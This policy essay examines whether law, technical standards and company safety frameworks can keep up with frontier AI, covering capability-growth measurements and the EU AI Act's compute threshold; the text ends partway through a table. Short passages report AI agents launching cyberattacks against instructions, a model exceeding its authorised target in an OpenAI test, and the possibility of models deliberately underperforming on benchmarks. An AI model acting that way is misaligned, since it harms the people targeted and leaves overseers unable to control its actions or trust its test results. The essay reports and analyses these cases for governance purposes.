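# Whether binding law and industry standards can keep pace with frontier AI capability

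## What it means for law to keep pace with a technology

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A few companies build them and release new ones every few months. Governments regulate technologies mainly through statutes, which are laws that a legislature passes and that courts or regulators can enforce. A statute usually takes years to write and put into effect. When a technology changes faster than its rules, legal scholars call the resulting gap the pacing problem. Lawmakers, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about whether statutes, industry standards or anything else can close that gap for frontier AI. People had similar disagreements over railways, food additives and personal computers.

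### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is the standard treatment of the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor, argues that legislators tend to write rules as if circumstances will not change. In 1990, for example, the US Congress tied a scale of penalties to the existing limit on ozone in the air, although the same statute required the regulator to review that limit every five years. When the regulator changed the limit in 1997, the penalties stopped making sense, and years of litigation followed. Marchant also argues that the institutions that could correct such rules have been getting slower. Legislatures often act only after a disaster, agencies must produce more and more analysis before they can issue a regulation, and a single court case can last for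 years.

The Delaney Clause is probably Marchant's best example of law lagging behind science. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. Researchers soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals cause some cancer in laboratory animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contain traces of potential carcinogens. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could do that, and Congress did not do so until 1996. Marchant calls cases like this one anecdotal, and much of the chapter's other evidence about law consists of specialists saying that regulation in their field is behind. This evidence is enough to show that law can lag by decades, but not how often it does.

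David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Companies and customers have by then arranged their affairs around the technology and will fight to keep it.

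The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma are distinct, though easily confused. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have solved the pacing problem, but on the first day it still would not know which law to pass. Collingridge advised keeping decisions correctable by holding several technical options open and not depending on a few very large installations with specialised, expensive equipment. Frontier AI is moving in the opposite direction, with a handful of developers and enormous data centres.

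*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often caught up with technology despite the dilemma. A new engine, for example, emits familiar chemicals that regulators know how to study, and countries cleaned up cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. The article counts catching up as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Regulators also did well with aviation and nuclear power, where accidents are rare and hard to predict, because technically competent organisations run those systems and can build in several layers of protection.

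The article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, which fairly describes a general-purpose AI model. So the problem of knowledge looks bad for frontier AI, and the problem of control looks somewhat less bad, since a regulator would have only a few companies to watch.

### How rules fail when a technology changes

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, questions the comparison of law and technology to two runners in a race. Some existing law usually applies to a new technology. Bennett Moses retells a joke by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case over a butter churn because there was no law of churns. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, goes further and argues that law can keep up with technology and is often far ahead of it.

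Existing law covers more of AI than it may seem to. Fraud is illegal whether a person writes the message or has a model write it. In *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, the International Center for Law & Economics recommends that regulators apply existing statutes on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI while they gather evidence. Negligence law covers accidents. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) point out in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that a court can ask whether an autonomous system's design was defective, whether its warnings were adequate and whether its operator was careless, as it would with any machine.

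Computer-crime law applies too. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation, whatever the tool, so a person who directs an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) to break into a network commits a crime. The law is harder to apply when nobody told the agent to break in, because a prosecutor would need to find a person who intended the break-in, and there may not be one. Bengio (2026), in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, described agents from leading companies that had launched cyberattacks contrary to their instructions, and said that the agents' actions would be crimes if a human had committed them.

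Existing law therefore covers a good deal and still leaves trouble, which Bennett Moses sorts into four kinds.

- A new kind of conduct may need a rule that nobody has written. Until California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, no American statute specifically made frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the government.
- It may be unclear how an existing rule applies. In 1976 Congress extended copyright to works in any medium "now known or later developed", wording meant to last. Dickinson and Frazier note that courts nevertheless struggle to apply it to works that people make with AI.
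- A rule may cover too much or too little. A ban on vehicles in a park, meant to keep the park quiet, would catch a silent and harmless "bubble car" and might miss a noisy "hover car" passing overhead. Legislators in California and New York have tried to pick out the riskiest AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Dickinson and Frazier object that many more models than intended will cross such a threshold. A small model with one dangerous skill, on the other hand, could stay below it.
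- A rule may lose its purpose. In 1992 Congress set out to compensate copyright owners for copying onto digital tape, and then people gave up tape and copied over the Internet. If a regulator let banks accept a customer's voice as proof of identity, voice-cloning software would undo the reason for that rule in much the same way.

Careful drafting is of limited help in keeping law up to date with technology. In Bennett Moses's example, a legislature wants safer cars. A law that requires anti-lock brakes favours one device. A law that requires every car to stop within a set distance treats all brakes alike, but it is unfair to a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The legislature can keep bringing the rule closer to its real goal until it reads "All must act so as to preserve human life", which is too general for any manufacturer to apply.

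AI legislators face the same trade-off between precision and durability. A compute threshold is precise but goes out of date quickly, while a duty to avoid catastrophic harm would never go out of date but would give developers almost no guidance on which tests to run. Bennett Moses concludes that no wording can make a law adaptable in advance, so agencies, courts and law-reform bodies have to keep revising the rules.

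### Statutes, standards and company policies

Rules for frontier AI come in three layers, and only the top one, statute, is law in the ordinary sense. The middle layer is the technical standard, a detailed specification that experts agree on in a standards body, such as a method for assessing the risks of an AI system. The bottom layer is the company's own safety policy, often called a safety framework, where the developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them.

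| Layer | Who writes it | How fast it can change | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | A legislature, often with a regulator filling in the detail | Usually years | Regulators, prosecutors and courts |
| Technical standard | Committees of experts, many of them from industry | Usually years, though a revision needs no vote in a legislature | Nobody directly, until a law or contract gives it force |
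| Company safety policy | The company that builds the model | Days, if the management agrees | The company itself, unless a law or contract makes the policy binding |

Company safety policies are by far the quickest rules to change and the easiest to abandon, so lawmakers have begun to combine them with legal duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks but leave the fast-changing details to the companies.

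In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body for AI modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) reply in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities statutes and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. An AI body would need a statute and an agency behind it first, because otherwise its rules would bind only the companies that chose to join.

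### Too late, too early, or never done

Some heads of AI companies think the law that would restrain them lags dangerously. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be…*, reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Council's member states in September 2026 to set safeguards. At the same meeting, the computer scientist Bengio went further and asked for licences like those governments require in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, under which developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls Congress unprepared and wants some immediate measures as well as a bipartisan commission like the one that followed the September 11 attacks.

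Bengio acknowledges that the future is uncertain and that many people suspect the companies of a marketing stunt, but argues that the possible harm is severe enough to justify acting now. The US government was unpersuaded, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global governance structure.

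Dickinson and Frazier take nearly the opposite view of timing. They argue that legislators who hurry get the details wrong, and that a bad statute is hard to remove because businesses reorganise around it and some come to depend on it. Mistakes made in large markets also spread. A California rule on furniture flammability became in effect a national standard, and it left potentially toxic flame retardants in homes across the country before people understood the health risks. Dickinson and Frazier would rather let judges extend the common law, the body of rules that courts build up case by case, and would put expiry dates on any statutes that legislators do pass.

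In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) traces a recurring cycle of wonder, fear and legislation back to the printing press. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that waiting has an "option value" because a government that holds off can act later with better information, while acting now may impose costs it can never reverse.

The Delaney Clause is good evidence for this side, because it bound regulators to Congress's early understanding of cancer for 38 years. But the common-law alternative also has a weakness, since a lawsuit usually begins after somebody has been hurt. Dickinson and Frazier concede that courts can be slow and reply that slowness is better than locking in a mistake. That is a good reply when money can repair the damage. When it can't, option value also gives a reason to act early, because a government that waits keeps its choices about regulation open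 but may lose the chance to prevent the harm. Much of the disagreement over timing therefore depends on how likely a sudden and irreversible harm is, which lawyers have no special knowledge about.

Ramzanali and Lenhart think the problem began long before frontier models. They adapt the programming concept of technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts that make software harder to change. Regulatory debt, as they define it, builds up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to a new technology and the companies that sell it. Officials improvise because the United States never settled the rules for the markets in personal data, cloud computing, search and app stores on which AI companies now build.

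In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to the latest Claude models. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but consider them badly incomplete. They want Congress to create an expert agency with powers over safety testing, competition and data.

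Such an agency would take years to build and would inherit the slow rule-making that Marchant describes, so it looks weak as a remedy for the next two or three generations of models. The proposal is more convincing as a diagnosis, because in the June episode the government moved very fast but lacked a law made for the job, with known criteria and a procedure that outsiders could follow.

### When a rule keeps pace

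A rule keeps pace with frontier AI if it covers the models that matter, if someone can check whether developers comply, and if it can bind them before the harm occurs. How quickly lawmakers act is a poor measure by itself, because an old rule can still meet these conditions and a new one can fail them on the day it takes effect.

A rule's coverage has to last through the next few generations of models, which is difficult for compute thresholds. Checking compliance takes someone outside the company who has both access and the skill to use it. Dickinson and Frazier are right that requiring companies to file audits that nobody in government can evaluate produces only the appearance of oversight. A rule also has to bind before the harm occurs, because in some cases catching up afterward is no use. This is the hardest of the three requirements for ordinary law to meet.

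Negligence law, for instance, applies to any model that injures someone. A court can order the developer to hand over its records, so its conduct can be checked, though slowly. But the court acts only after the injury, and until then only the fear of a lawsuit pushes the developer to be careful. A voluntary safety policy can cover the newest model before release, but nobody outside the company can verify that staff followed it or stop management from rewriting it the week before launch.

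## How fast AI capability grows and how long rules take

Comparing the speed of AI with the speed of law requires knowing how long AI capability takes to double and how long a rule takes to go from proposal to taking effect. The dates of laws are recorded, but doubling times are harder to measure because capability has no natural unit. Recent estimates range from about three to more than fourteen months, depending on what researchers count.

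### Task length

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and gives AI agents the same tasks. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the results. If a person needs time t for a task and the model's 50% horizon is h, the model's chance of success is roughly

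1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where a larger β means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h × 4^(−1/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster, so the figure does not mean that an agent can run alone for two hours. It also does not mean that the agent succeeds reliably on shorter tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

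The frontier horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Growth then sped up. In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough.

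In November METR published new results on longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and their time horizon, the length of task they can finish, doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). A 40-hour week is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon, and a rise that large in a little over a year also works out to a doubling every three to four months, although the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

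METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In its earlier task set, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be off if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that is still untested.

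### Messier work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, but much real work has neither. For the November update, METR also asked models to design AI evaluations it could use in its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations good enough, though Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

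OpenAI found similar unevenness in its own laboratory and published the data in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents monitor training runs well but fail about three quarters of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

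Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal company data to challenge the benchmark trend. At 80% reliability, agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Naam extrapolates horizons 33 and 41 times longer from the same models' benchmark scores. The comparison is rough, because Naam converts a general index of benchmark scores into METR-style horizons instead of using METR's own measurements, and critics have suggested that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. But these problems probably can't explain away a thirtyfold gap.

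For a legislature, whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing matters more than its size. If AI performance on real work trailed the benchmarks but improved at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would equal five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would give lawmakers an extra year and a half. Naam argues that performance on real work is also improving more slowly, citing OpenAI's internal figures from June to October 2026, but four months of data from one company is thin evidence for a trend.

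However, AI agents have also improved very quickly at commercial work with no neat answer key. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often evaluators found the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agent's success rate therefore rose more than 16-fold in about a year, but the failure rate fell by less than half, from 97.5% to 58.7%. Because it cannot exceed 100%, the success rate can double only once more.

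### Research judgement

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. The model under test proposes an experiment, and a second model, the same one every time, writes the code and runs it on a single graphics chip. The model under test then reads the results and decides what to try next, for up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty models attempted eight machine-learning problems, and at least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem. A model's compute multiplier compares it with the best expert attempt on a problem. If that expert needed 20 hours to reach some score and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2.

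Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of frontier models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. For the same models on the same problems, the quality of the final result has doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. Growth in the multiplier is more relevant to concerns that AI will speed up its own development, because experiments use scarce computing time, while growth in quality is more relevant to concerns about how good a solution a model can eventually reach.

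### Price and spread

Capabilities also get cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving every 3.2 months. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, far faster than Epoch's average. Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found declines of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the performance level, and another that found declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on a second.

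Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, spread capabilities further. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best of them about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026. In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less in 2025.

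The lag between frontier models and models that anyone can download sets a deadline for some rules, whether or not capability grows exponentially. If a frontier model acquires a dangerous skill today, downloadable models will probably have it within three to seven months. A law that takes effect later can still bind developers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### How long rules take

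The table counts months from the first formal proposal. The last column shows when an authority could first act against a company, which may be well before one does.

| Rule | First proposal | Adoption | Duties apply | Enforcement possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | 37 | 51 | 63 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
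| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| ISO/IEC standard on AI risk management | Not dated here | 48–60 | Voluntary | Only through a law or contract |
| Company safety frameworks promised in Seoul | May 2024 | 9 (deadline) | 9 | Only through a law or contract |

The European figure is so high partly because legislators had to add general-purpose models to a draft that predates ChatGPT. China's internet regulator didn't need a legislative vote. ISO and IEC, the international bodies behind the risk management standard, work by consensus among national committees. They took four to five years. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, called that far too long, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The Seoul row refers to a promise sixteen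 companies made at a 2024 summit to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025.

How long a law takes depends on when the count starts. California's SB 53 came into force twelve months after it was introduced, but its sponsor, Scott Wiener, added the duty to publish a safety framework only in July 2025, less than six months before the law took effect. Wiener had also introduced an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Counting from that bill, California took 23 months.

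### How much changes while a rule is on its way

If a rule takes L months to become binding and a measure of capability doubles every T months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) in that time. The next table gives this factor for three doubling times. For L, it uses the time to enforcement for laws, the midpoint of Meserole's range for the standard, and the publication deadline for the company frameworks. The figures are illustrative.

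| Rule | Delay in months | Growth if T = 14.6 (final score in TasteVal) | Growth if T = 7 (time horizon, 2019–2025) | Growth if T = 3.6 (time horizon, latest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 63 | 20 | 512 | 185,000 |
| ISO/IEC standard | 54 | 13 | 210 | 33,000 |
| SB 53 | 12 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Seoul frameworks | 9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| China's measures | 4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The horizon grew roughly 1,000-fold while Europe wrote the AI Act, assuming it doubled every seven months until the end of 2025 and every 3.6 months after that (56/7 + 7/3.6, or about 10 doublings). The figure of 185,000 assumes the faster pace throughout. It would apply to a law proposed now that takes as long as the AI Act did, if the current pace holds until 2032, though nobody has good evidence about what the pace will be then.

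Long delays also magnify small errors in T. With a doubling time of 4 months instead of 3.6, the five-year figure drops from 185,000 to 55,000. ErnestScribbler's variations moved the doubling time by nearly that much, so the formula cannot give even a reliable order of magnitude for a slow law. For a twelve-month law, the same change lowers the figure from 10 to 8, which seems unlikely to affect any policy decision.

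T may also keep shrinking. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. A calculation with a fixed T will be too low if that continues, and much too high if the slower progress that Naam sees in real work is the better guide.

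### What a growth factor leaves out

Danger does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. A roughly thousandfold rise from two seconds to half an hour might be harmless, while going from a day to a week could be enough for a model to carry out a whole cyberattack. Harm also depends on what a model tends to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol went past the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a developer's own test of one kind of misbehaviour, but it shows that harm can fall as capability rises from one model to the next.

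Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once models reach the maximum score. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. ExploitBench therefore cannot show any improvement in its successors. If a law used such a score to pick out the riskiest models, it would soon catch every frontier model, and regulators could not use the score to decide which to examine first.

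If legislators set a numerical trigger at m times today's best value, frontier models will reach it after T × log₂(m) months, where T is the doubling time in months. A trigger at ten times the current time horizon would last about 12 months at the latest growth rate and 23 at the old one. Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and at that rate it would pass a trigger set at ten times its current spending in 20 months. SB 53 took effect twelve months after it was introduced, so at the latest growth rate a tenfold time-horizon trigger in a similar bill could be out of date by the day the law took effect.

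Rules about conduct, such as computer-crime law or a duty to report serious incidents, hold up better because they contain no numerical threshold for AI capability to exceed. This is a good reason not to treat the 185,000 figure as a measure of how far law has fallen behind. Having no threshold helps less with duties to test a model before release, because what they achieve depends on the tests that exist at the time.

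### Tests fall behind as well

The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing systems. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls the problem "verification asymmetry", meaning that capabilities grow quickly but the capacity to check them does not. Taylor set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company. The article proposes a set of public, standardised testing tools as a remedy.

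METR's own record is the best evidence for this view. Evaluating a model is fairly quick. METR launches about a thousand attempts, reruns the ones that break, and has people check for cheating, which usually takes at least one or two weeks in total. Even so, in May 2026 its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Writing harder tests takes much longer. METR warned the same month that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it published results from a harder set in late November. At the latest rate, the frontier horizon would have more than tripled between those two dates.

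Time horizons get harder to measure as models improve. To find out how long a week-long task takes, METR has to pay a professional, and preferably several, to spend a week on it. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the human hours needed for each new test rise about tenfold a year. METR has so far coped by estimating most of the human times in its new task set.

Jaffe and Sherburn avoid part of this problem by scoring tasks on an open-ended scale, where the best possible result is far beyond what an expert can reach. A model that outperforms every human therefore still gets a meaningful score. Each task took about 30 hours to design. Measurement can probably keep up with capability, at least for work whose results can be scored numerically.

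Testing for safety is harder than testing for capability. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told ITU's participants that the science of controlling AI is "mostly nonexistent", a bleak view even among people who worry about AI. ITU's more modest point, that today's tests look for risks somebody has already thought of, is difficult to dispute. Harder tasks will show that a model can do a week's work, but they will still miss dangers their designers never considered.

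## How the EU AI Act was written, overtaken and amended

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on others that it called high-risk, required some transparency about a third group and left the rest alone. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Companies that build such systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work and make sure people can oversee them.

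This approach suits a product with one purpose. Both the maker of a CV-sorting tool and the regulator know that the tool is for hiring. But a general-purpose model can sort CVs, write software and explain chemistry. Tekla Emborg pointed out in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the proposal did not define general-purpose AI and created no duties for anything outside its listed categories. A company that built a hiring tool on a language model would have been responsible for the tool, but the company that trained the model might have had no duties.

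### The chapter that ChatGPT made necessary

The Commission drafts EU laws, but the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree to them. They were still negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and reached 100 million users in two months. A law on AI that ignored such models had become hard to defend, so Parliament and Council added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). According to Emborg, negotiators fought over frontier models until the last weeks in December 2023, and industry lobbied to keep the underlying models out of the law altogether.

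The lobbying failed. Parliament voted for the Act in March 2024, the Council approved it in May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models took effect a year later.

The new chapter (Articles 51 to 56) has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

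The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The chapter does not specify which tests providers should run, but a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, fills in much of that detail.

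### What the threshold presumes

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition moves with the frontier, so it can't go out of date, but it is hard for a company to apply to a model it hasn't finished training. The legislators therefore added a compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP).

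A provider can contest the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider must use evidence of the model's capabilities to show that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model that falls below the threshold in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

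Engineers usually estimate a language model's training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. For example, two hypothetical models might each train on 15 trillion tokens.

- Model A has 400 billion parameters. Its training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. It is above the line, so its provider takes on the upper tier's duties unless it can rebut the presumption.
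- Model B has 70 billion parameters. Its training takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. It is below the line and carries only the ordinary duties.

A provider can check the estimate against its hardware. If ten thousand chips each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that peak, together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

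Developers do not cross the Act's compute threshold by accident. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's reasoning that training takes considerable planning, with computing capacity set aside in advance. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, estimates that developers would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. The regulator could therefore hear about a frontier model before that run starts, although there would be nothing to test yet.

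This early warning is one of the main arguments for using compute. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can verify compute without seeing a company's secrets, and that it singles out well-funded developers. Compute also correlates with capability. Across 231 language models, larger training runs produced models that were better at predicting text. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but a developer can run them only after training and could train a model to deliberately score badly.

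Compute is still hard to verify in practice. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the Act lets regulators demand records from cloud companies. They suggest comparing the two estimates above, since a large gap between them would be suspicious.

### Capability that compute does not count

Models can now improve their answers by reasoning at length before giving them, but the European Commission's *Recital 111* counts only the computation a provider uses to improve a model before deployment. If Model B's provider lets it reason ten times as long on each question, Model B might beat Model A on hard problems while its official figure stays at 6.3 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues deliberately exclude the computation used for this reasoning because it happens after the developer has finished its work. This divides responsibility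 sensibly, but it makes the threshold a poorer guide to what a model can do.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, is a second way around the line. Suppose that Model A writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions and Model B trains on them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the solutions adds 8 × 10^23 operations to Model B's total, and training on them adds about 4 × 10^23. The total rises to roughly 7.5 × 10^24, which is still below the line, although Model B has gained some of the skill that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train into Model A.

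The result changes if the provider generates many solutions and keeps only the best, as developers often do. If Model A wrote ten solutions for each one that Model B trained on, generating them would take 8 × 10^24 operations and bring Model B's total to about 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Whether Model B is presumed to pose a systemic risk could therefore depend on whether discarded solutions count. Recital 111 includes "synthetic data generation" in the total. Erben and colleagues would rather treat it as a separate process, because developers can store such data and reuse it for other models, and nobody can say how much computation a given example took.

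Better algorithms have a slower effect. Each year they reduce the compute developers need to reach a given level of skill, so increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed compute threshold.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, which creates the opposite problem. Training compute for notable models rose four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024. If that pace continued, compute grew roughly 40- to 70-fold between the political agreement of December 2023 and August 2026. A threshold that marked the frontier in 2023 now covers many ordinary models. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and the price falls every year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months.

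Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, based on how many models a regulator can examine properly. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could then concentrate on the ten to twenty most advanced, and the presumption would no longer cover Model A. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, but to ease the burden on their own companies.

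More distilled and efficient models would fall below a higher threshold. Erben and colleagues rely on the Commission's power to designate those models individually, which works only if someone at the AI Office notices them. The risk is probably small for companies that also train very large models, because the AI Office is already in contact with them. A company that makes only small, efficient models could go unnoticed for some time.

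Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that technology has overtaken the Act twice. Its drafters first wrote rules for finished products, just before general-purpose models took over. They then tied the new chapter on general-purpose models to training compute, just before developers turned to reasoning at run time. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively.

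The history is right, but the second miss was much less serious than the first. The 2021 proposal placed no duties on the developers of these models. Run-time reasoning has made it harder to decide which models belong in the upper tier, but the duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report what goes wrong make as much sense for a reasoning model as for any other.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect, the Commission proposed postponing them. Negotiators expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed over products that already have their own EU safety laws, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The two institutions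 signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk deadline.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose models: duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models: enforcement | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
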